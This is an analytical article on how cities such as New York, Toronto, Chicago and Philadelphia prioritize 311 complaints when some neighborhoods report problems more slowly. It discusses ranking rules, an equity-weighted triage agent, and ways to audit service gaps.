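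This correction fails if poor service discourages people from calling, because the area's reporting rate then falls along with its rank. It also fails for incidents that nobody reports. The feedback can widen or narrow a gap, depending on how residents react to poor service, and the studies of policing can't show how they react when the problem is potholes or heat.

### A triage policy trained with an equity term

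The most direct attempt to write fairness into an objective for New York complaints is *Scaling the Queue*, a Cornell Tech study (Aldridge, Donat and colleagues, May 2026). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its choices to earn more. The study's agents handle complaints about boilers, elevators, heat, scaffolds and other matters. Depending on the type of complaint, an agent can inspect at once, escalate, group the complaint with similar ones, or defer it.

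The reward at each step is

reward = α₁ × speed − α₂ × cost + α₃ × equity + α₄ × retention

where retention refers to keeping housing units occupied or available, and the weights α add up to 1. The choice of weights is a political decision, as the researchers acknowledge, and they recommend publishing it. In its original form, the equity term is

equity = −| E_high / N_high − E_low / N_low |

where E is the number of correct escalations in high-income or low-income areas and N is the number of complaints from those areas. The term is zero when both groups get the same number of correct escalations per complaint, and becomes more negative as the gap grows.

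The results vary by type of complaint. For boilers, the researchers trained on about 667,000 records and tested on 167,000. The better of two learning methods caught 98.7% of the defects by sending inspectors to about 36% of the boilers, and roughly one in five of those visits found a defect. That trade may be sensible, since the reward function penalizes a missed defect 26 times as heavily as a wasted visit. But the researchers divided the records at random instead of by date, so the test doesn't show how well the agent would perform in a future year.

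The heat test simulates an agency that handles up to four complaints a day. The program draws each outcome from probabilities based on past data. Over a simulated year, the best agent closed about 101 violations, compared with 80 for random choices. New York can receive thousands of heat complaints in one cold day, so this result is weak evidence of how the agent would perform in January.

For elevators, a simple rule that Aldridge and colleagues identify as the city's current one did better than either learning method. The paper's text and table give different scores for the same policies, but the current rule does best in both. The agents for another group of complaints did not work on 2020 data that the researchers had held back. They describe their agents as prototypes for supporting decisions, which seems right, and recommend that staff make the final choice.

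They report that the city's current rule gives the poorest areas fewer correct escalations per complaint than the richest, even for complaints of equal severity. An agent trained with the equity term came close to equal rates while handling about 4% to 7% fewer complaints. The researchers compare this modest reduction with Liu and Garg's finding that setting response targets equitably requires only a small trade-off.

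Aldridge and colleagues admit that because the equity term divides by complaint volume, it reflects unequal reporting unless something corrects the volume first. If an agent correctly escalates 10 of neighborhood A's 100 complaints and 15 of neighborhood B's 146, the rates are nearly equal and the penalty is close to zero. But A has 100 incidents and B has 73, so B gets about twice as many escalations per incident.

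The paper does propose a correction. It estimates each area's readiness to report, ρ, from the number of complaints C and the number of duplicates D among them, then uses ρ to estimate the number of incidents:

ρ = 1 − D / C

estimated incidents = C / ρ

Many duplicates per incident are a sign that people report readily, so they should raise ρ, but this formula lowers it. For A, with 37 duplicates among 100 complaints, ρ is 0.63 and the estimate is 159 incidents. For B, with 83 duplicates among 146, ρ is 0.43 and the estimate is 338. An agent that equalized escalations per estimated incident would give B more than twice as many as A, a worse result than using the uncorrected complaints. Liu and colleagues' estimator avoids this mistake by dividing the duplicates by the number of days in which people could have sent them.

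The paper also doesn't make clear whether its reported results include the correction. It describes the correction in one place as part of the reward and in another as the most important extension still to make. The near-equal rates therefore don't establish that each neighborhood's problems got equal attention.

The paper's proposals on feedback loops are more convincing. One is to give the agent extra reward for escalating complaints from areas with few recent escalations, and another is to escalate a random sample of low-priority complaints. The random sample would use some inspections, but it would show what the agent is missing among the complaints it ranks low.

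### The case for counting reports

Report counts have advantages over these more elaborate objectives. They take almost no work to produce, and anyone can check them. Ranking by them also responds directly to residents, which is part of what a complaint service is for. If 40 people report a broken playground gate, a council member can reasonably want it fixed before a more dangerous defect that no one has noticed.

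Severity scores can be biased too. In Chicago, one group of inspectors found critical violations 16 times as often as another, and some language models rate a message's urgency differently depending on its tone or language. A biased score can be harder to challenge than a count because residents can't easily see how the software produced it.

But a complaint count reflects only the people who report, and it is less transparent than it seems because danger, foot traffic and slow service can all raise it. The count is more useful for deciding which incidents to inspect sooner than for setting their final priority. An inspector can then find that a branch with many complaints is harmless before the city sends a crew, although areas that are slow to report would still wait longer for an inspection.

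Strict ranking has its own effects, even when the scores are accurate. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares it with a system that gives each category a fixed share of the budget. Suppose a city has 100 dangerous incidents, 80 in the north and 20 in the south, and 100 minor ones, 20 in the north and 80 in the south. The fixed-share system assigns two-thirds of repairs to dangerous incidents and one-third to minor ones.

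| Repairs available | Strict ranking, north / south | Fixed shares, north / south |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90 / 60 | 90 / 60 |
| 75 | 60 / 15 | 45 / 30 |

The north and south each have 100 incidents. With 150 repairs, both strict ranking and fixed shares give the north 1.5 times as many repairs as the south. With 75 repairs, strict ranking gives the north four times as many, while fixed shares keep the ratio at 1.5. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking, the relative gap between groups can become arbitrarily large as resources become scarcer.

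They treat this as a reason for caution about ranking, but fixed shares also have a drawback. With 75 repairs, strict ranking deals with 75 dangerous incidents and fixed shares with only 50. If the scores measure danger, accepting the larger gap prevents more injuries. If the scores partly measure who reports, the south loses repairs for no good reason, and it loses the most when budgets are tight.

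### Toronto's priorities

Toronto's transportation division prioritizes potholes by safety, judged from the size of the pothole and the type of road, according to the City of Toronto's *311 Customer Communications* (2026), a June report to the city council. This rule is easy to explain, and it should give two potholes of the same size on similar roads the same priority, no matter how many people report each one.

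Requests from residents account for only 5% of the city's pothole repairs. Crews find and repair the rest proactively, work the city says it does "with an equity lens" toward priority neighborhoods. This probably limits the effect of unequal reporting more than any adjustment to the ranking could, because crews can repair potholes that no one has reported. The report gives no figures for how much the priority neighborhoods gain.

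If busier roads get higher priority, people on a quiet residential street will wait longer for the same repair, and someone who cycles there every day may find that unfair. But residents can see that choice and argue about it, which would be harder if the delay came from a low report count.

Other services in Toronto work differently. Each division sets its own priorities according to the type of service, its budget and the effect on residents, and most rank risks to safety and well-being higher. The initial priority depends on what the resident writes, so a vague description could leave a serious problem ranked too low until staff investigate. Before May 2026, people who reported a pothole received a table of road types, traffic volumes and deadlines, and had to work out which deadline applied. The city planned to replace the table by the end of the year with an expected completion date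 for each request.

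## Comparing ranking rules and correcting for slow reporting

Unlike Toronto's pothole crews, some departments learn about most problems from residents. These departments have to rank the reports, and the rule they use affects how much a neighborhood loses when its residents are slow to report.

### Four incidents under three rules

Suppose two areas each have one severe incident and one minor one, all of which began 10 days ago and remain unfixed. People in the second area report incidents half as quickly as people in the first. In both areas, people report severe incidents at four times the rate of minor ones. The table shows each incident's average score under three ranking rules and the chance that nobody has reported it yet.

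| Incident | Raw count | One ticket per incident | Slow area's count doubled | Chance of no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, fast area | 4 | 1 if reported | 4 | 2% |
| Severe, slow area | 2 | 1 if reported | 4 | 14% |
| Minor, fast area | 1 | 1 if reported | 1 | 37% |
| Minor, slow area | 0.5 | 1 if reported | 1 | 61% |

Ranking by raw count favors severe incidents, as the city would want, but it also favors the fast area. In this example, the severe incident in the slow area still ranks above the minor one in the fast area. If the fast area reported five times as quickly as the slow area instead of twice, the severe incident in the slow area would average only 0.8 reports and rank below the minor one.

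Counting one ticket per incident removes the fast area's advantage among reported incidents, but it also removes the information about severity that duplicate reports provide. An agent that merges duplicates and passes on only the primary report does both. The city then has to judge severity from something else, such as the category or an inspector's score.

Doubling the slow area's counts puts both severe incidents ahead of both minor ones and treats the two areas alike. To do this, the city must know that people in one area report equally severe problems half as quickly as people in the other. Duplicates can provide an estimate, but for New York's street trees, the right multiplier for Queens relative to Manhattan could be about two or almost one, depending on the statistical model.

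### Small counts and missing reports

Real counts vary around these averages. In the simple reporting model, the minor incident in the fast area has more reports than the severe one in the slow area 18% of the time, and the same number another 21% of the time. Doubling the slow area's counts reduces these figures to 11% and 10%. Most of the remaining mistakes occur because nobody has reported the severe incident, so doubling its count has no effect.

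Doubling also overcorrects among the incidents on the city's list. With unreported incidents excluded, severe incidents average 4.1 reports in the fast area and 2.3 in the slow one, and minor incidents average 1.6 and 1.3. Doubling the slow area's figures gives 4.6 for severe incidents and 2.5 for minor ones, so the slow area now outranks the fast one at both levels of severity. Doubling inflates the count because it also doubles the first report, which every listed incident has in either area. Doubling only the rate of later reports would avoid this, but it would give zero to every incident that only one person has reported.

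No multiplier can help incidents that nobody has reported. With 100 incidents of each of the four kinds, about 74 of the slow area's 200 incidents would have no report after 10 days, compared with about 39 of the fast area's 200.

### Ranking by estimated start time

A city can also leave the counts alone and adjust the dates. It estimates when each incident began by subtracting the average reporting delay, 1/λ, from the date of the first report, then ranks incidents by that estimate instead of by report date. This takes no extra crew time, but the city needs a delay estimate for each type of incident in each area, and some people in fast-reporting areas will wait longer.

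Suppose someone in Manhattan reports a hazardous tree on Monday morning, and someone in Queens reports a similar one on Tuesday morning. The estimated reporting delays for such trees are 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. Subtracting these delays suggests that the Manhattan hazard began early Saturday and the Queens hazard early Friday, so the Queens tree moves ahead.

Reporting delays vary so much that the Queens tree in this example would actually be the older one only about 52% of the time. The rule therefore compensates Queens only on average, over many trees.

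The rule would also tend to rank minor incidents above severe ones if the city applied it across different types of incident. In the example with four incidents, the average delays are 2.5 and 5 days for the severe ones and 10 and 20 days for the minor ones. If all four first reports arrived on the same day, the minor incident in the slow area would rank first and the severe one in the fast area last. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* proposes start-time ranking only for incidents of the same type.

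A new sort order would matter only if inspectors followed it. *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (Liu and Garg, 2024) explains that the dashboard New York's tree inspectors use sorts incidents by category and then by age. From 2019 to 2023, inspectors reached 29% of hazards later than at least one more recently reported hazard in the same borough. They may have had good reasons, such as a shorter drive, but the order on the screen clearly doesn't fully determine the order of inspections.

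### Faster response where reporting is slow

Another correction is to give slow-reporting areas more inspectors or crews, so that a quicker response makes up for the late report. In *NYC trials Cornell Method to improve services* (Payne, 2023), Zhi Liu, lead author on the duplicate-reports study, described the aim as making "the overall delay" similar across neighborhoods.

For the highest-risk tree incidents in New York, the median end-to-end delay was within two days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens, according to *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*. If every borough had the same delay, incidents in Manhattan would take about twice as long and those in Queens about 40% as long, so a council member from Manhattan would probably object.

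The researchers calculate that if the city cut the waits for inspection and repair to a day each in Queens, the Bronx and Staten Island, total delays there would be about the same as in Brooklyn. They would still be longer than in Manhattan, where crews have typically dealt with an incident before residents of any other borough would have reported a similar one. The city needs to measure each step separately because adjusting for slow reporting would do little for the Bronx, where people report high-risk trees quickly but the city is slow to deal with them.

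Faster response also can't make up for very long reporting delays. People in Queens take an estimated 110 days longer than people in Manhattan to report a typical root or sidewalk problem. Even if the city repaired the Queens problem on the day someone reported it, the total delays would match only if the Manhattan repair came 110 days after the report.

### Setting response targets fairly

Cities often divide crews between areas without publishing a reason, but many publish response targets. San Francisco and Philadelphia aim to repair potholes within three days 90% of the time. Houston tells managers to use past performance to set each target at a level that departments can meet 90% of the time. This keeps targets realistic but can carry past differences in service into the new targets.

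Liu and Garg studied how to set such targets for New York's tree inspections. The city's published targets were 14 days for hazards and eight days for illegal tree damage, although inspectors usually reached hazards sooner. Parks department staff told the researchers that the targets were too inaccurate to guide their work.

In Liu and Garg's model, each type of request in each borough has its own queue. The city divides its inspection capacity among the boroughs, and each borough guarantees part of its share to each queue. When a queue is empty, the others use its capacity. If a queue has guaranteed capacity for m inspections a day and s requests a day arrive that the borough intends to inspect, then

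P(wait longer than z days) ≤ e^(−(m − s)z)

A borough that can do 10 inspections a day and receives nine requests a day can promise to inspect 90% of them within about 2.3 days. If requests rise to 9.9 a day, the borough can only promise 23 days, because its spare capacity has fallen from one inspection a day to 0.1. Targets therefore draw on the same spare capacity, and halving a target doubles the amount it needs.

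To compare plans, the researchers gave each type of request in each borough a cost:

cost per request = r × [πz + (1 − π)D]

Here r is the priority of the request type, π is the share of requests that inspectors reach, z is the target, and D is a penalty for requests they never inspect. The efficiency measure adds up the cost of all requests. The equity measure takes the difference between the highest and lowest borough costs for each type of request, then adds up these differences. The price of equity is the percentage increase in total cost when a city chooses the fairest plan instead of the most efficient one.

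The price is zero if the efficient plan already gives every borough the same cost for each type of request. It is large in absolute terms when boroughs differ a lot and the city has little spare capacity. The efficient plan makes each target proportional to 1/√(s × r), so if two boroughs' requests have the same priority but one borough sends four times as many, its target is half as long. It would get the shorter target even if it had no more problems than the other borough and its residents reported more of them.

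Real requests don't arrive at a steady rate, and the parks department receives more than it can inspect. The researchers therefore also ran simulations with the 75,076 inspection requests from 2019 and the actual number of inspections on each day. They replaced z with the median wait and set D at 100 days. A search program tested thousands of ways to divide the inspections, and the researchers tried the best plans on data from 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2020 because of the August storm. In this table, 1 is the city's actual performance and lower numbers are better.

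| Plan | Total cost, 2019 | Gap between boroughs, 2019 | Total cost, 2022 | Gap between boroughs, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.660 | 0.621 |
| Fairest | 0.902 | 0.426 | 0.718 | 0.532 |
| Balanced | 0.808 | 0.447 | 0.665 | 0.495 |

All three plans did better than the city on both measures in every year tested. In 2019, the fairest plan cost 12.8% more than the most efficient one, but the balanced plan cost only 1% more and reduced the gap between boroughs almost as much. On the 2021 data, the fairest plan had a lower total cost than the plan meant to be most efficient, so year-to-year changes can outweigh the added cost of a fairer plan. Allowing inspectors to work in any borough would have cut the efficient plan's cost by another 5.1%, not counting the additional travel.

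Part of the improvement comes from inspecting fewer minor requests. The new plans inspect nearly 90% of hazards, compared with about 80% in practice, but in many boroughs they skip as many as 80% to 90% of requests for some minor services, such as pruning. Residents who asked for pruning might not consider this an improvement. Liu and Garg say a city could change the objective if it finds this unacceptable, although other requests would then wait longer.

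The equity measure also counts only the wait after a problem is reported. The balanced plan raises Manhattan's share of inspections from 7.2% to 9.1% and cuts the Bronx's from 11.6% to 9.2%, although Manhattan residents report tree problems faster than anyone else in the city. Making waits after the report more equal can therefore shift inspections toward people who already report problems sooner. Liu and Garg note that a city could add estimated reporting delays to the calculation to equalize end-to-end delays, but they did not do so.

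The simulations also leave out what happens after inspection. Laufer, Pierson and Garg found in *End-to-end Auditing of Decision Pipelines* that, at the same predicted risk, the parks department was more likely to inspect trees in lower-income areas. After inspection, however, it was more likely to order and complete work in higher-income areas, even for trees with the same risk score. Work came about two days sooner where neighborhood income was 10% higher. These preliminary results suggest that later decisions could undo a correction made at the inspection stage.

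### Outreach

Outreach can bring in reports that nobody would otherwise have made. If it doubled the slow area's reporting rates in the example, the share of severe incidents still unreported after 10 days would fall from 14% to 2%, and the share of minor ones from 61% to 37%.

In Buffalo's Clean Sweep program, city staff and police officers go door to door in underserved neighborhoods, introduce themselves and listen to residents. Some residents said they later formed block clubs or began calling 311, according to Vital City's *Revealing Hidden Signals in City Hotline Data*. These individual accounts don't measure how much reporting rose, but they fit O'Brien's finding that outreach increased reporting in Boston.

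Successful outreach can make a neighborhood look worse. Bloomberg Harvard City Leadership Initiative's *When Residents Report* (2025) warns that an increase in 911 and 311 calls may mean that people have become more willing to report problems, not that conditions have declined. A city would also need to update its multipliers as reporting changes. If it kept doubling an area's counts after residents there had begun reporting as readily as people elsewhere, it would favor that area over others.

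Outreach takes staff time, and it needs crews to follow up, or the new callers may soon give up on 311.

### Scheduled and random inspections

Inspectors who go out without waiting for a complaint can find problems that nobody has reported, though some visits find nothing. Balachandar and colleagues describe how New York's health department randomly picks blocks each week for its block-by-block rat inspections.

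Regular visits can take years to reach every street. In fiscal year 2025, New York pruned 64,673 street trees in its block-by-block program, about 12% of those eligible. At that pace, a crew would reach each block about once every eight years. If a problem started at a random time between visits, the next crew would arrive four years later on average, much longer than the estimated reporting delay even for a root problem in Queens. Scheduled work is therefore better suited to preventing slow deterioration than to finding newly broken limbs.

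The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the City’s Complaint-Based Approach to City Services* (2024) concludes that the city relied too heavily on complaints and that this harmed its budget, safety and equity. The inspector general's letter to the mayor draws on eight audits from 2015 to 2022. One found that the health department completed 97.8% of complaint-based food inspections within 21 days but inspected only 43.9% of high-risk establishments as often as the state required. Another found that the department investigated 84.2% of air pollution complaints within 24 hours but gave only 16.5% of polluting facilities their annual inspection. Departments seem to drop scheduled inspections when they are short of staff, perhaps because nobody is waiting for a response.

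The Chicago Office of Inspector General (2024) estimated that moving $2.9 million a year from street repairs such as pothole filling to preventive maintenance could have saved $69.5 million over 15 years. The office assumed that sealing cracks makes a street last one year longer, the low end of the expected one to three years. The savings from some other proactive work are less clear. The health department would have needed 56 more inspectors to complete the required food inspections, and the transportation department would have needed seven times as many engineers to follow best practice on traffic signals.

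The advisory's evidence on equity is weaker. It quotes the city's finding that residents of mostly white North Side neighborhoods were more likely to file 311 complaints, but that alone doesn't establish that residents elsewhere under-report problems.

The inspector general asked the mayor's office to have departments plan services around need, risk and long-term budgets. The mayor's office agreed that the city needed a proper balance between complaints and routine work, and gave examples of what it was already doing.

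Chicago made one such change in tree trimming, where crews now work through all the trees in an area instead of driving from one complaint to the next. The City of Chicago's *Area Trimming* page reports that trimming "improved by 352%" between the spring quarters of 2022 and 2023. The page doesn't specify what the percentage measures or which neighborhoods gained, so the figure is better evidence that the crews became more efficient than that the service became fairer.

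### What New York's parks department did

According to *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, the parks department was "actively considering" start-time ranking, more resources for slow-reporting neighborhoods, and proactive inspections where people report less. The clearest change since then concerns planting new trees rather than dealing with dangerous ones.

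In fiscal year 2025, New York City's parks department stopped accepting requests for new street trees. It now plans to plant trees across the whole city on a nine-year cycle, starting with the neighborhoods most vulnerable to heat. The old system had a backlog of more than 42,000 requests and waits of up to seven years, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Arboricide! City Quietly Axes Street Tree Requests* (2025). Jennifer Greenfeld, a senior parks official, told the City Council that under the old system, "we're really just serving communities who know how to request trees."

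Council members objected strongly. In citymeetings.nyc's *New tree planting strategy and its implications* (2025), Robert Holden describes a constituent who asked for a tree and was told to expect planting in her area between 2033 and 2036. Susan Donoghue, then the parks commissioner, acknowledged some people would wait longer but said every council district would get trees. She said the change was mostly about efficiency, because contractors could plant whole blocks and remove stumps at the same time. Adam Ganser, who heads the advocacy group New Yorkers for Parks, blamed budget cuts.

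NYC Parks reports that it planted 8,856 trees in the most heat-vulnerable neighborhoods in fiscal 2025, more than in any year since a heat program began in 2018. The end of requests can't account for all of that, since the city had also set aside $136 million for planting in such neighborhoods. The program has continued under Mayor Mamdani, and NYC Parks credits its concentrated planting for a record-breaking season. Liu and Garg's research team helped with the plan by building a tool to schedule blocks by need and geographic balance.

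The response to dangerous trees has changed less. The department had already moved away from a request-based approach before the research began. The City of New York reported that the department removed over 1,000 fewer trees in the first four months of fiscal 2019 than a year earlier because it was putting high-risk work ahead of jobs such as removing small dead trees. The department has since expanded scheduled pruning from 3% of eligible trees in fiscal 2021 to 12% in fiscal 2025. But inspectors' dashboards still sort incidents by category and age. Liu and Garg write that the department has not finished revising its response targets or used their results.

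The department's main performance figures count time only from the inspection, so they leave out both the wait for a report and the wait for an inspector. According to NYC Parks' *Managing Tree Risk*, the department aims to deal with extreme risks within seven days of inspection and high risks within 28. In fiscal 2025, it met these targets 96% and 99% of the time, respectively.

A bill before the City Council would require more routine tree inspections, a smaller backlog of low- and moderate-risk work, and response standards for all inspected trees. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 575* (2026) lists it as still in committee. Staffing may be the larger obstacle. New Yorkers for Parks' *Testimony to NYC Council on Trees* reports more than 30,000 unresolved requests for tree care and too few forestry staff for inspections and preventive work.

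### Legal challenges, old estimates and gaming

Judging by the argument over planting, any correction will probably face opposition from people who have to wait longer. Multipliers are especially open to objection because they officially give one resident's report more weight than another's. Weights based on race would be the hardest to defend in the United States, where courts apply strict scrutiny to government decisions that classify people by race. Weights based on measured reporting delays don't classify people by race, but opponents could still challenge them because the delays correlate with race in some cities.

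A city could make the same correction without publishing a weight for each neighborhood. It could promise everyone the same total time from an incident's estimated start to its repair, which would require faster responses where people report slowly. A single standard would be easier to defend than separate weights, but it would still depend on estimates that residents can't easily check.

Estimates can also go out of date quickly. In 2022, the median wait for an inspection of illegal tree damage was 71 days in Queens and 12 in Manhattan. For requests from the first half of 2023, it was 3 days in Queens and 41 in Manhattan, according to a spreadsheet that Liu and Garg shared with the department. The 2023 medians may be too low because they leave out requests that were still waiting. A city that used the 2022 figures to assign inspectors could still have sent more to Queens just as waits in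 Manhattan grew longer.

Liu and Garg's plans used data from 2019 but still did better than the city's actual practice in 2022. Reporting rates may also change more slowly than backlogs, except where outreach or a popular new app changes people's habits. A city can re-estimate the rates every year, but small neighborhoods may not produce enough duplicates in a year for a reliable estimate.

Publishing a rule can also encourage people to game it. If every report from a slow area counts twice, someone there who makes three unnecessary calls adds six points to an incident's score. Counting distinct people instead of calls would prevent this, unless the caller is anonymous or recruits friends. Start-time ranking is harder to exploit with repeat calls, because the extra duplicates would raise the area's estimated reporting rate and so reduce the time the city subtracts for reporting delay.

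Callers can still choose a more urgent category. New York's inspectors give hazards priority over pruning, but the first caller decides which category a report goes in. Among trees inspected in Queens from 2019 to 2022, the average risk score was 7.36 for those reported as hazards and 7.16 for those reported for pruning. People who know that "hazard" brings an inspector sooner may therefore get faster service for trees that are hardly more dangerous. The difference in risk could be larger among all requests, because inspectors may visit only the most worrying of the trees reported for pruning. The department could find out by inspecting a random sample of the pruning requests it would normally leave uninspected.

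## Checking whether service has moved between neighborhoods

A city that adopts an agent will probably judge it by figures the city already publishes, such as the median time to close a report. Closing duplicates quickly lowers that median, even if repairs slow down. Suppose residents send 300 reports about 100 incidents. Before the city adopted the agent, repairs took 4 days and the city closed every report when the crew finished, so the median was 4 days. Now the agent closes the 200 duplicates within 0.1 day, and the city closes the 100 primary reports when crews finish the repairs after 5 days. The published median falls to 0.1 day per report, but the median per incident rises to 5 days because everyone waits a day longer for repairs.

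Comparisons between neighborhoods go wrong in the same way. Suppose residents of a second neighborhood send only 120 reports about their 100 incidents.

| | Fast-reporting neighborhood | Slow-reporting neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Reports | 300 | 120 |
| Time to repair | 5 days | 5 days |
| Median closing time per report | 0.1 day | 5 days |
| Median closing time per incident | 5 days | 5 days |

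Measured by the median time per report, the city seems to serve the fast-reporting neighborhood 50 times as quickly as the other, although repairs take equally long in both. If repairs in the fast-reporting neighborhood slowed to 20 days, its median would still be 0.1 day.

Counting incidents fixes this, but a shift may still not show up in a citywide average. Suppose the north and south of a city have the same number of incidents. If the average wait falls from 5 days to 3 in the north and rises from 5 to 7 in the south, the city's average stays at 5. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Philadelphia took an average of eight days to close graffiti removal requests in 2025, with a median of five, and suggests that the city's neighborhoods might not need more attention on graffiti. These citywide figures could be the same even if some neighborhoods waited two days and others three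 weeks.

### Keep every original report

A city has to start keeping records for an audit before the agent starts work, because it can't recreate them later. It should store each message as the resident sent it, everything the agent decided about it, the version of the model, prompt and threshold the agent used, and the reason for closing the report. An auditor can then count by report, incident or person, undo merges of duplicate reports, and apply a different rule to the same reports.

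*1,058 Philadelphia Addresses Have Called 311 More Than Twenty Times* (Jain, 2026) uses the city's public records to group 553,308 requests by address. Those 1,058 addresses made up half a percent of all addresses but 6% of requests. One of them, 2114 South 8th Street, had 87 reports of illegal dumping in 709 days, and the city closed every one. A performance report would count 87 completed requests, but the repeated reports suggest that the dumping kept coming back or that nobody dealt with it. The city's most common reason for closing requests from such addresses was that it had referred them elsewhere. An agent that kept only primary reports could erase this pattern of repeat complaints.

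Outsiders can run some of these checks if the city publishes its data. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg got similar results when they repeated their New York analysis with public data alone.

Even good records can't show that a duplicate label is correct or that a crew did the work. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Stringer Audit Finds NYC Parks Sidewalk Inspections and Repairs Move at Snail’s Pace* describes an audit that recommended fully training parks department staff to flag duplicate requests. The Comptroller's *Comptroller Scott M. Stringer Audit Reveals Mismanagement* reports that a 2014 audit found the department had paid contractors for pruning the wrong trees and for pruning they never did.

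### Run the agent beside the old process

For the first few weeks, staff can keep making the decisions while the agent processes the same reports and only records what it would have done. Suppose staff pick 100 of a week's 500 reports for a quick inspection. The agent also picks 100, and 70 reports are on both lists. Of the 30 that only staff picked, 20 are in the south, compared with six of the 30 that only the agent picked. The city would learn, before the agent affected any inspections, that using it would give the south 14 fewer a week.

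The lists don't show which choices are better. To find out, the city can inspect all 60 reports on which the agent and staff disagree. If the problems in the agent's 30 turn out to be more dangerous than those in the staff's 30, the shift may be justified. Agreement is also weak evidence of a good choice, since an agent trained on past decisions will tend to repeat the staff's mistakes. Inspectors should therefore also check a few of the 370 reports that neither picked.

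A trial like this can't show how residents will react, because nothing changes for them. For example, an unclear closing message may discourage people from calling again. The trial also can't show feedback between inspections and later records, which builds up only after the agent starts to act.

Changes to intake are also hard to test this way. In December 2026, Philadelphia launched its first 311 app built in-house, according to *The city launches a reimagined Philly311 app* (File, 2026). A new app, or an AI search like New York's, may change who files reports, so there is no old process receiving the same reports to compare it with. A city could first advertise the tool in a few randomly chosen districts, then compare the change in reporting there with the change elsewhere.

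That comparison works less well for an agent that ranks repairs, because districts share crews. If the districts with the agent gain three crews and the others lose those three, the difference between the two groups is six crews, twice the number that moved.

### Compare incidents of equal risk

One neighborhood may get fewer repairs than another simply because its trees are healthier. An audit should therefore compare incidents that inspectors consider equally dangerous. Laufer and colleagues did this for each decision New York's parks department makes about a reported tree. They tested whether these probabilities change with the median income of the area:

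P(inspection | report, income)

P(work order | inspection, income)

P(work completed | work order, income)

They also tested whether the wait for an inspection and the wait for the work after it vary with income. They ran every test with and without adjusting for risk.

Comparing the average risk scores of inspected trees between neighborhoods could mislead an auditor. Suppose a city inspects every tree with a risk score above 5. The trees that qualify score 6 and 7 in one neighborhood, and 6 and 11 in another. The averages are 6.5 and 8.5, so the second neighborhood seems to face a higher standard, although the rule is the same in both.

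Adjusting for risk is hardest at the first decision, because a tree that nobody inspected has no risk score. The researchers trained a model on inspected trees to predict the score from the request's category, the location, the month, the department's weekly capacity and the area's demographics. If inspectors tend to pick the worst of several trees that look alike in the records, the model will overestimate the risk of those they skip. The later tests can use the inspector's score, so they are more convincing.

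| Decision | Areas that did better at equal risk |
|---|---|
| Whether to inspect | Lower-income |
| How soon to inspect | Higher-income |
| Whether to order work | Higher-income |
| Whether to complete the work | Higher-income |
| How soon to complete it | Higher-income |

An auditor who checked only which trees were inspected would have concluded that the department favored poorer areas. Laufer and colleagues suggest that earlier audits, which concentrated on inspections, may explain this result. If so, the department improved the decision that auditors were watching, while poorer areas remained at a disadvantage in its other decisions.

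Small differences at several steps can also add up. Suppose the department inspects 70% of reported trees in a poorer area, orders work on 30% of those and completes 80% of the orders. About 17% of the reported trees get the work. If the figures in a richer area are 60%, 40% and 90%, about 22% get the work, even though the department inspects a smaller share of the reported trees there. These percentages are invented, and the study's findings are preliminary and cover only part of the data. But a city could use the same approach to check an agent, by testing its merging, ranking and closing decisions separately.

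The comparison works only if inspectors score alike. Chicago's restaurant inspectors did not, and if strict inspectors work mainly in one part of a city, the same score means a different level of danger there than elsewhere. Having two inspectors score the same sample of trees would reveal such differences. Even with consistent scores, the comparison would still leave out trees that nobody reported.

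### Measure the whole delay in each neighborhood

The next check includes the time before the first report. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg looked at New York's most dangerous reported trees, which inspectors had scored 11 or 12 out of 12. For each incident, they used their model to estimate the reporting delay, then added the recorded waits for the inspection and the work. The median total was 2 days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens.

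The study included reports made up to June 2020 and tracked repairs until September 2022, so every report had more than two years of follow-up. An audit that stops tracking too soon leaves out incidents still waiting for repair, which makes the slowest neighborhood look faster than it is.

In Manhattan, the median waits for the inspection and for the work were each under a day, so most of the delay came before the report. In Queens, most of the delay probably came after the report. The researchers' main model estimates an average reporting delay of 4.3 days for a typical top-risk hazard in Queens, which would leave about 10 of the 14 days for the parks department's inspection and work. This split is rough because it subtracts an average for one kind of incident from a median for all the most dangerous ones. The researchers also found that faster work after the inspection would help Queens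 more than faster inspections.

The ratio between the two boroughs' total waits depends on the model used to estimate reporting delays, but the large gap in the department's own waits does not, because those come from its timestamps. The plain version of the model puts the reporting delay at about 12 days in both boroughs, which would make the totals about 13 days in Manhattan and 22 in Queens. Queens would then wait less than twice as long as Manhattan instead of seven times as long, but still more than a week longer.

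To check an agent, a city would compare these delays before and after the agent starts. It should estimate reporting delays from the original reports, using the same rule to match duplicates in both periods. Otherwise, an agent that missed more duplicates in Queens would make people there seem slower to report, even if their behavior hadn't changed.

### What response times alone can show

Most public comparisons are simpler and measure waits from the time of the report. Jain's *18 Days in 19142. Four Days in 19103* (2026) analyzed about 466,000 Philadelphia requests from 2024 and 2025 and found that the median wait was about 54% longer in lower-income ZIP codes than in higher-income ones. Jain's *Poor Philadelphia Neighborhoods Wait Twice as Long for 311 Service* (2026) reports medians of 7.4 and 4.8 days, so the "twice" in its title overstates the gap.

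A city spokesperson, Sharon Gallagher, replied that ZIP code and income do not affect how the city delivers services. She pointed to extra services in Center City and to abandoned properties in poorer areas, which take more work. To test this, Jain compared requests of the same type. Abandoned vehicle complaints took about 150 days in lower-income areas and 135 in higher-income ones, a gap of 11%. Broken alley lights took about 65 and 45 days, a gap of 44%. Both gaps are smaller than the overall gap of 54%, which suggests that the mix of requests explains only part of the difference.

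Jain's other finding, which may matter more, is that the city took real action on 27.9% of closed requests in lower-income ZIP codes and 49.7% in upper-income ones. A comparison of closing times would miss this difference. But the percentages don't account for risk or for what the city is allowed to do. Jain once reported a tree leaning toward his house from the yard of a condemned building. He waited two months for a response, and it turned out that Pennsylvania law lets the city act on private trees only after they fall and do harm. The analysis also includes only requests with a closing date, which leaves out those that were still open.

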